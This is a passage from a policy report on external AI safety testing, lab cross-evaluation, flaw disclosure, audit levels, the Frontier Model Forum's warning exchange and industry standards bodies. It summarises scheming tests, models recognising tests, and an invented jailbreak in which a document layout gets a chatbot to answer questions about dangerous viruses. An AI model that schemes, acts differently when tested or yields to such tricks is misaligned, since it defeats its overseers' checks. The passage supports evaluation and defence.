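2. **Access.** List the model versions, records and staff the evaluator will see, and which safeguards the developer will switch off.
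3. **Time.** Allow enough for the evaluator to follow up surprises.
4. **Confidentiality.** Name the kinds of information the evaluator must protect. "Anything we consider sensitive" is too broad.
5. **Publication.** Give the evaluator the right to publish its conclusions, whatever they turn out to be.
6. **Reply.** Let the developer correct factual errors by a fixed date and print its objections beside the report. It should not be able to edit the verdict.
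7. **Retesting.** Repeat the relevant tests after a repair or a major change to the model.

It is easy to underestimate how much time evaluators need. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, an evaluator who tries it 300 times still has about a 5% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.99³⁰⁰). Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs, and someone has to read the unusual ones. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones.

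### What each level of access can reveal

| The evaluator gets | It can find | It cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Failures that ordinary users could meet | What the model can do when safeguards are off |
| The model with some safeguards off | Dangerous abilities that refusals would hide | Why the model behaves as it does |
| The model's written reasoning | Some plans to cheat or deceive | Plans that the model does not write down |
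| The weights and internal activity | Signs that the model recognises a test, and hidden knowledge | How the company uses the model |
| Earlier versions and training records | Problems that arose during development | Whether managers acted on them |
| Internal records and interviews | Skipped tests, gaps in monitoring, ignored warnings | Whatever the company conceals successfully |

Evaluators have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. Much of the risk depends on procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo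 stood to gain from its recommendation, because it had already taken steps to become an embedded evaluator, but its reasoning is still sound, since testing a final version cannot show what an earlier one did.

In September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

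Wide access doesn't guarantee a useful result, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. An evaluator who works inside a company without a defined question may write a long report that reaches no clear conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and report publicly on each. "Our monitors cover every internal use of this model" is a suitable claim, because a single unmonitored use would disprove it.

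### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other, 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with those four models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interrupted the tests. In its report of 27 August, OpenAI (2025) described four areas.

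| Area | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Users try to make the model break rules set by whoever deployed it | Both Claude models and o3 protected a password every time; Claude did slightly better than o3 at keeping to the rules |
| Forbidden requests | 60 harmful questions, each in about 20 versions | Both Claude models, o3 and o4-mini mostly held firm; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave way much more often |
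| Invented facts | Questions about people and obscure facts, without web access | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini gave more right answers and more wrong ones |
| Scheming (covertly working against the developer or user) | 13 scenarios, 100 runs each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse |

The results on invented facts depend on whether one counts wrong answers or compares them with right ones. In one test, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. Suppose two models are each right half the time they answer, but one answers 30 questions out of 100 and the other answers all of them. The cautious model makes 15 errors and the other makes 50, though the cautious one leaves 70 questions unanswered.

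Averages can mislead in the scheming test too. A model that schemed in 65% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 12 would average 5%, the same as a model that schemed in 5% of runs of every scenario. The two models would need quite different fixes. OpenAI therefore also counted how many scenarios had scheming rates below certain thresholds.

OpenAI found a serious fault in its own method. The software that graded answers to the forbidden requests often marked polite or partial refusals as failures, particularly when they came from Claude. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Publishing only the raw scores would have made a competitor's models look worse than they were.

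The summary of Anthropic's results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily than comparable Claude models. It also reports that no model was egregiously misaligned. A company has little reason to invent a finding that a rival's model beat its own best model, so this result is more believable than praise for Claude would have been.

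OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions. Each company knew its own models better, and the tests put models under artificial pressure, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI had also developed many of the tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, which may have made them easier for Claude.

It is hard to trace any change to the exercise. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 flattered users less, invented fewer facts and resisted misuse better, but it had launched GPT-5 almost three weeks before publishing the results. It also said Anthropic's findings confirmed priorities it already had. Anthropic does not seem to have published a list of changes. The clearest benefit was to the tests, because each company saw its models in situations its own staff had not thought of.

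### Why rivals have not repeated it

In August, after the tests but before the two companies published the results, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools. It alleged that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models, as Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted. Anthropic said at the time that it would still allow access for safety tests. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba argued that such collaboration mattered more as AI entered a "consequential" stage, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

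No other pair of frontier developers appears to have published a two-way test. Anthropic has since run automated tests on several competitors' public models, but that needs no agreement. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a new testing deal. Ehsan (2026), relying on a summary of that reporting, writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons.

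Ehsan suggests several obstacles to cross-testing. A tester learns where a competitor's model is weak, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning also creates legal risk. If a company released a model after a rival had warned about it, Elon Musk said, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly cannot stay voluntary, because whoever starts it takes on risks that other companies can avoid by staying out.

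Both companies completed the voluntary 2025 exercise, but they tested models that any customer could already use, so neither learned many secrets. Tests of unreleased models would be more valuable and much harder to agree on. A law requiring every frontier developer to accept such tests would remove the disadvantage of going first.

### Safe harbour for independent researchers

Most outside researchers have no contract with the developer, and ordinary terms of service may forbid the tests they want to run. In late 2023 and early 2024, Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was showing that its image generator reproduced scenes from films. Without an account, a researcher can't finish the work, even if the company never threatens to sue.

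*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks companies for two voluntary commitments. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its system in good faith and follow established practice for reporting security flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, it promises not to close their accounts. The company must not be the only judge of good faith, as it was under the terms that Meta and Anthropic then used. Otherwise it could withdraw protection from researchers who embarrass it.

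A company can promise not to act against people who test its models, but it can't stop a prosecutor or a copyright owner from doing so. A badly drafted promise could also protect people who cause real damage and call it research.

AI companies protect outside researchers unevenly. In 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all offered some protection to people who looked for security bugs, but a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may not count as a security bug. Anthropic and OpenAI have since paid invited researchers to look for weaknesses in particular safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 programme on biological risks offered $25,000 for a complete success and required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement, so the findings went mainly to OpenAI. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published standard protections for AI research that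 its customers can adopt. Researchers still have to read each company's terms before they begin.

### Flaw reports and coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public. In 2023 a team that included researchers at Google DeepMind found that ChatGPT could reveal text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. The ordinary customs of computer security were enough to handle a rival's test of a model, without any special agreement.

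AI lacks many of the procedures and institutions that support those customs. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed three additions: a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept all kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and a shared centre that passes reports to everyone affected. Many products run on the same few models, and several developers' models may share a flaw, so a researcher who reports it to only one company can leave the others' users exposed.

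A good report states the product and version, the time, what happened, what should have happened, how to reproduce the problem, how often it occurs, and who could be hurt. Frequency is particularly important for AI. A software bug usually appears every time someone follows the same steps, but a model may fail once in 20 attempts, so an engineer who tries five times may see no failure and close the report.

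In this invented example, a university researcher finds that an AI office assistant sometimes emails a confidential file to the wrong person when two contacts have similar names.

- **Days 1–3.** She repeats the task 200 times with fake files and accounts she controls, and the assistant makes the mistake 14 times (7%). She does not try it on real users.
- **Day 4.** She sends the company a report with the version number, times and records of all 200 runs, and proposes to publish on day 90.
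- **Day 10.** The company replies that it tried the task ten times and saw nothing. At a rate of 7%, ten clean runs happen almost half the time, so she asks it to try 200.
- **Day 18.** The company confirms the flaw. She finds the same fault in another firm's assistant built on the same model, and the coordination centre alerts that firm and the model's developer.
- **Day 55.** The company installs a repair. She runs 200 new tests and sees no errors, which makes a remaining rate above 1.5% unlikely. She runs 400 more without an error, bringing that limit down to about 0.5%.
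- **Day 80.** The other firm asks for two more weeks and shows her a repair in testing. She agrees, because users would otherwise be exposed, but she refuses an open-ended delay.
- **Day 104.** She publishes the failure rates before and after the repair, the affected versions and both companies' replies.

The company could have mishandled this by suspending her account on day 2 for unusual activity, closing the report because nobody had hacked anything, or offering her money on condition that she never published. A developer that wants reports should check whether its own staff would do any of these things.

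### Tests by governments

Government institutes can sometimes get access that universities can't, and they don't sell competing products. The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take control of the agent's session about 50% of the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one working day. Finding specific flaws that led the company to change its product is better evidence for outside testing than a favourable report would be.

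Access still depends on politics. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American officials had checked them. Anthropic did not share its Mythos model with the institute. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to American reviews before release.

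The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also runs joint tests. Its *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first trial, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes led in November 2024. In the next exercise, in February 2025, members used ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, to test two models with downloadable weights. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy, then had both people and a language model judge the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic judge both varied with the language and the type of harm. A model that passes in English may therefore be less safe in another language, and an English-speaking evaluator who relies on software to judge the answers may not notice.

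The third exercise, in July 2025, turned to agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The UK AI Security Institute lists nine participants, including Kenya and the European Commission but not the United States. The participants were mainly trying to learn how to test agents, so their scores don't reliably show which agent is safest.

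### AI Assurance Levels

"Independently tested" can mean that outsiders spent two days with a chatbot or six months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits.

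| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mostly judges one system | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and examines the whole company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and decisions | Not yet feasible |
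| AAL-4 | Can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the model. A company could fail an AAL-2 audit, and a very safe company might have had only an AAL-1 audit. Advertisers will be tempted to conflate the two, so an audit report should always give the level and the verdict together.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine models and the companies that build them, including the companies' security, internal use of AI and how they make safety decisions. They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. If an auditor approves a model with a certain filter and the company later removes the filter, the approval should lapse automatically.

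The top level, AAL-4, addresses what Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and cut emissions during them. The problem is harder with AI, because a model may detect a test even when its developer is honest. Nobody can yet provide AAL-4, so every audit available today leaves some room for deception.

### Who chooses, pays and restricts the evaluator

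A developer can influence an evaluation even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose it hires five evaluators separately, and each has a 30% chance of missing a certain flaw. The chance that at least one misses it is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), so if the developer can choose which report to publish, it can probably publish one that doesn't mention the flaw. Companies should therefore announce tests before the results are known.

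Payment puts subtle pressure on outside testers, since those who want another contract have a reason to be lenient. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers and lets them choose their methods, but its own staff rate the severity of the findings and write the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Control over the reports seems a more serious problem than payment, because readers never learn how the testers themselves would have described the results. xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers, so readers cannot assess the testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers.

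The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, whose readings other inspectors sometimes checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The risk from an AI model is harder to measure than smoke, which leaves more room for biased judgment. A central fund for AI auditors, paid for by all frontier developers, would be reasonable to try.

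Brundage and colleagues also recommend disclosing financial ties and requiring people to wait before moving between auditors and developers. They want a body with government-approved standards to oversee the auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, however, are planning a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Many who worked on the audit proposal belong to organisations, including METR and Apollo, that could win work from it. The Decoder reported that AVERI itself has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. These donors may sincerely want more scrutiny, but an auditor with the same funding should have to disclose it.

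Shared beliefs can cause distrust even without financial ties. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about catastrophic AI. Those ties could affect which dangers an evaluator looks for, but they do not make its measurements wrong. The best defence is to let people with other views repeat the tests. This is especially important while the science of evaluation is in doubt, as Huo (2026) observed in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Government testers have interests too. When CAISI reported in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than American ones, the US commerce secretary used the report to promote American AI.

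### When evaluators should keep secrets

Developers have good reasons to insist on some confidentiality. An evaluator may see unreleased products, unfixed weaknesses, or details that would help someone steal a model. Without a promise of secrecy, a company would probably show outsiders much less. Accountants and product-testing laboratories have worked under such promises for decades.

When a developer must approve an evaluator's report, readers can't tell what the evaluator had to leave out. METR tested GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR said so prominently and added that this was not true of its other reports. That disclosure helped, but outsiders couldn't know whether METR had softened its wording to get the report approved.

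A company can protect its secrets without controlling the evaluator's public conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or an edited version. The evaluator should write that public version and state what kind of information is missing and who asked for its removal. The evaluator should also be free to say, in one sentence that the developer cannot veto, whether the missing material would change a reader's view of the risk.

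## Sharing safety information and setting standards among competitors

A company that learns of a dangerous flaw in its model can fix it without telling anyone, but rivals train their models in similar ways, so theirs may well have the same flaw. Six large developers have agreed to share warnings about such flaws, and in 2026 three of them began planning a body to set common safety standards. Both projects depend on how far the law lets competitors cooperate.

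### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published in March 2025, all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three categories of information:

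- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who may be behind the attempts and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

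The Frontier Model Forum and its members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections of its information-sharing agreement. The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that a narrow agreement brings together the teams who can fix a problem and spares them many loosely relevant messages.

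Members may use what they learn only for safety and security. They can improve their filters, design tests, plan for attacks or train a model to close a known gap. The Forum also built legal and technical systems to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has described these systems only in general terms and has not explained publicly what happens to a member that misuses a warning.

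Companies that pool safety warnings can each learn about many more flaws than they would find alone. Suppose each of six companies has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw in a given month, independently of the others. If all six share what they find, each has a 74% chance of learning about the flaw (1 − 0.8⁶). If one member keeps its discoveries secret, it still has a 74% chance, but the other five drop to 67%. The secretive member loses nothing unless the others notice and stop sharing too, which would return everyone to 20%. Because sharing is voluntary, members have to rely on goodwill and on noticing who never contributes.

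### A warning from discovery to repair

In this invented example, Forum members Alder and Birch both sell chatbots. Alder's testers find that laying out a long document in a certain way gets Alder's chatbot to answer questions about dangerous viruses that it normally refuses. The trick works in 60 of 200 attempts.

Alder blocks the layout on its own service the same day. Its safety team then writes a warning with sample documents, the success rate, the affected versions and a general description of the fix. The team leaves out customers' names, Alder's next launch date and the rest of the filter's design, because Birch doesn't need them. A lawyer checks the warning against the agreement, and on the third day Alder sends it through the Forum's private channel to a few named people at Birch. Alder keeps the list short because the warning contains a working jailbreak.

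Birch tries the trick 200 times on its own chatbot and succeeds 18 times, or 9%. Its engineers generate thousands of harmless documents with the same layout and train the filter on them, which the agreement allows. They then run 300 new attempts, all of which fail, and check that the chatbot still answers ordinary questions from biology students. While testing, they find a second layout that gets past Alder's repair, and they warn Alder in return.

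Birch's sales staff are not allowed to tell a hospital that Alder's chatbot helps people grow viruses, and its researchers are not allowed to use Alder's documents to make Birch's chatbot better at reading long files. The second rule is harder to enforce because a filter that understands documents better may also refuse fewer harmless requests.

The process could break down at several points. Alder might delay its warning, because sending it means admitting to the flaw. Birch might try the trick only a few times, find nothing and set the warning aside. And a developer outside the Forum, such as xAI or DeepSeek, would not hear about the flaw unless somebody warned it separately.

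### What the members have exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had "successfully shared" information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

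Both accounts come from the Forum itself, and neither includes figures or a detailed example. Outsiders can't tell how many warnings the members exchanged, whether all six contributed, how long a typical repair took, or whether a company held back its most serious discovery. The members have good reason to keep the warnings secret, but that doesn't justify withholding the totals.

A confidential reporting system can still publish a good deal. NASA, for example, collects reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers, removes identifying details, and publishes many of the reports in a database. The Forum has only six members, so it would have to remove more detail to keep readers from guessing which company had which problem. It could still publish annual figures on how many warnings members sent in each category, how many members sent at least one, the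 typical time to a first reply, and the share of warnings that led a recipient to change something. An outside auditor could check the figures against the Forum's records.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" as if they meant the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum wants policymakers to distinguish between them, because a system designed for one may work poorly for another. The last column of the table applies the Forum's distinctions to the invented jailbreak.

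| | When it happens | Who communicates | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously, often before any harm | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | To learn and prevent | Alder warns Birch |
| Incident reporting | After an event that meets a set definition | Usually a company to an authority | To let the authority oversee the industry | Someone uses the trick to cause serious harm, and Alder notifies the state |
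| Incident response | As soon as somebody identifies an incident | The affected company and whoever can help | To contain the harm and recover | Alder shuts down the feature and traces the user |

A law requiring companies to report every odd result could overwhelm officials with trivial cases, but under a purely voluntary system they might never hear of a serious one. The Forum therefore favours precise legal definitions for serious incidents and voluntary sharing for near misses and early signs. It also warns that reports are no use to an authority that lacks the staff to act on them.

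The Forum's most debatable advice is that taking part in an information exchange should not trigger a duty to report. Companies would certainly share less if every warning to a rival started an official inquiry. But a company that has told its competitors about an incident should still have to tell the government if the incident meets the legal definition. Otherwise companies could use the voluntary exchange to avoid reporting embarrassing incidents.

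The Forum also asks for deadlines that leave time for a thorough analysis. AI laws could allow that time and still require a quick first alert by setting a later deadline for the explanation. The European Union's cybersecurity rules for essential services, for example, require an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report after a month.

### The exchange on model copying

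The agreement's best-known use so far concerns adversarial distillation by competitors. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. They call it adversarial when an outsider does it on a large scale in breach of their terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

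In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. It cited people familiar with the matter. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reported this a day later but credited Bloomberg, so it does not confirm the story independently.

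Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, made the safety case to a congressional subcommittee in June. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) argued that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards. Foreign governments could use the copies in cyberattacks, and if a developer releases a copy openly, criminals in any country can use it without safeguards. This danger is real, but it also applies to models that weren't copied, because people can remove the safeguards from any model they can download.

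The commercial motive is at least as plain, since a cheap imitation takes sales from the original developer whether or not anyone misuses it. According to Anthropic, the accounts mostly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, which customers pay for. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models much sooner than many people had expected. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that many suspected distillation, while some thought Moonshot might have obtained advanced American chips despite export controls.

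The exchange therefore probably served both safety and commerce, in proportions that outsiders can't measure. An exchange mainly about safety would focus on accounts that harvest answers about weapons or hacking, and would treat an American start-up that did this like a Chinese company. If the companies pursue everyone who copies their coding answers, they are mostly protecting revenue. That is legitimate when the copying breaks a contract, but it wasn't the purpose of the Forum's agreement.

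The companies also have to be careful because the copiers are their competitors. If Google describes the pattern of a copying campaign and Anthropic decides for itself which accounts to close, they are doing ordinary security work, but a court might see a boycott if they agree to refuse service to a named rival. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable".

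### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law rests mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The government can prosecute the worst cases, and customers or rivals who are harmed can sue for three times their losses.

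An agreement among competitors can be unlawful even if its purpose is to protect safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids led to shoddy and dangerous work. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend their rule by arguing that competition was bad for safety.

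Cooperation on safety can also make products worse. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the introduction of those controls. The companies had agreed to share their patents, and the government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete to install the equipment first. They settled without admitting guilt. AI developers who promise not to compete on safety features could harm the public in the same way.

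What AI developers agree to do therefore matters more than whether they call it safety.

| Joint action | Effect on competition | Legal risk | How to lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a vulnerability | Usually small, since each company still decides what to build and sell | Low | Leave out prices, customers and launch dates |
| Agree on a test | Depends on who can pass it and what happens to those who fail | Moderate | Let outsiders help write it, publish the reasons and allow appeals |
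| Agree to delay a product | Customers lose a choice they would have had | High | Let each company decide alone, or let a government impose the delay |

Information about vulnerabilities is the easiest kind to defend sharing under antitrust law. In 2014 the two American antitrust agencies stated that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The information is technical, and companies that use it compete just as hard as before. In the hypothetical example, Alder's warning to Birch would become legally riskier if it included Alder's launch date, because Birch could then relax its own schedule.

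Agreeing on a test is common in other industries and usually lawful, but companies can use a test to shut out rivals. In the 1980s makers of steel electrical conduit packed the annual meeting of an American fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. A maker of plastic conduit sued and won in the Supreme Court. In AI, companies might agree on a test that only a company with full control over its users can pass. Developers who let people download their models would fail it even if the models were harmless.

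An agreement among competitors to delay a product comes closest to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Any company may lawfully slow down by itself, and several may do so at about the same time for similar reasons. The legal risk arises when each company makes its promise to slow down depend on the others. Yet in the two-developer example, care can be worthwhile for one developer only if its rival is careful too, so solving the problem requires the kind of commitment most likely to break the law. No court appears to have ruled on such an agreement among AI developers, and a judge might give some weight to an extreme danger, but a company's lawyers would be unwise to count on that.

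### Proposals for legal protection

In 2015, Congress passed a law that shields companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. Congress wrote the law to expire and has had to extend it. It does not obviously cover information about a model that helps with biological weapons or tries to escape its developer's control.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a similar exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A person familiar with the bill said it had become part of an annual defence bill, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). As described there, the exemption would not authorise a joint delay.

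On 15 September, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could coordinate on safety without an exemption, and pointed to airlines as a precedent. He is probably right about warnings and most kinds of test. His claim is much weaker if he also meant an agreement on pace, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for three days earlier.

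Lehane's position is compatible with Meserole's request in June, because a company can believe its conduct is legal and still want the authorities to say so. Companies can already describe a plan to the Department of Justice in advance and request a letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge it. A favourable letter would not stop a competitor from suing, but publishing it with the plan would let outsiders see what the three companies proposed to do together.

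### From Hassabis's proposal to the September talks

Before the September calls to slow down, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had both asked for national standards. Amodei published a policy essay alongside Anthropic's legislative proposal on testing frontier models. He wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that would have the power from the first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

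Hassabis preferred to start with a voluntary scheme. On 14 July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American standards body funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. His plan has these stages:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any model that reaches the threshold counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not people can download it. Weaker models are exempt.
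2. Developers voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception.
3. It replaces outdated tests, perhaps every quarter, and gradually develops secret ones so that companies cannot train their models to pass.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, frontier models must pass them before anyone can release them in the United States.
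5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown.

In his essay, Hassabis promised only that the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. He went further in an interview with Axios, saying he envisaged a majority of independent members (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Without a majority, the independent members could be outvoted on every decision.

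The heads of Microsoft and Microsoft AI endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, Kahn reported. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical argument for starting voluntarily, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the scheme mandatory. Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Trump administration was considering such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets.

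The federal plan then stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A Chinese account of the same reporting by The Information, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia had publicly opposed new rules, and that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

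Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that in early September Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also pressing for industry-led standards and more coordination on the pace of development, which they argued could prevent a race to the bottom. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with both companies on a body based on Hassabis's idea, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Eight days later, Stan reported, Altman promised the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and asked governments to set standards, both at home and jointly.

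President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax, and Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific.

### What is known about the planned authority

On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies were going ahead with the body without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, explain how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests, but nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

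The sources also described a list of possible leaders that included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation organization METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes could have a conflict of interest, since SAFA would certify auditors and METR could be one of them. She might know more about testing than any other candidate, but she would have to stay out of decisions about METR and its competitors.

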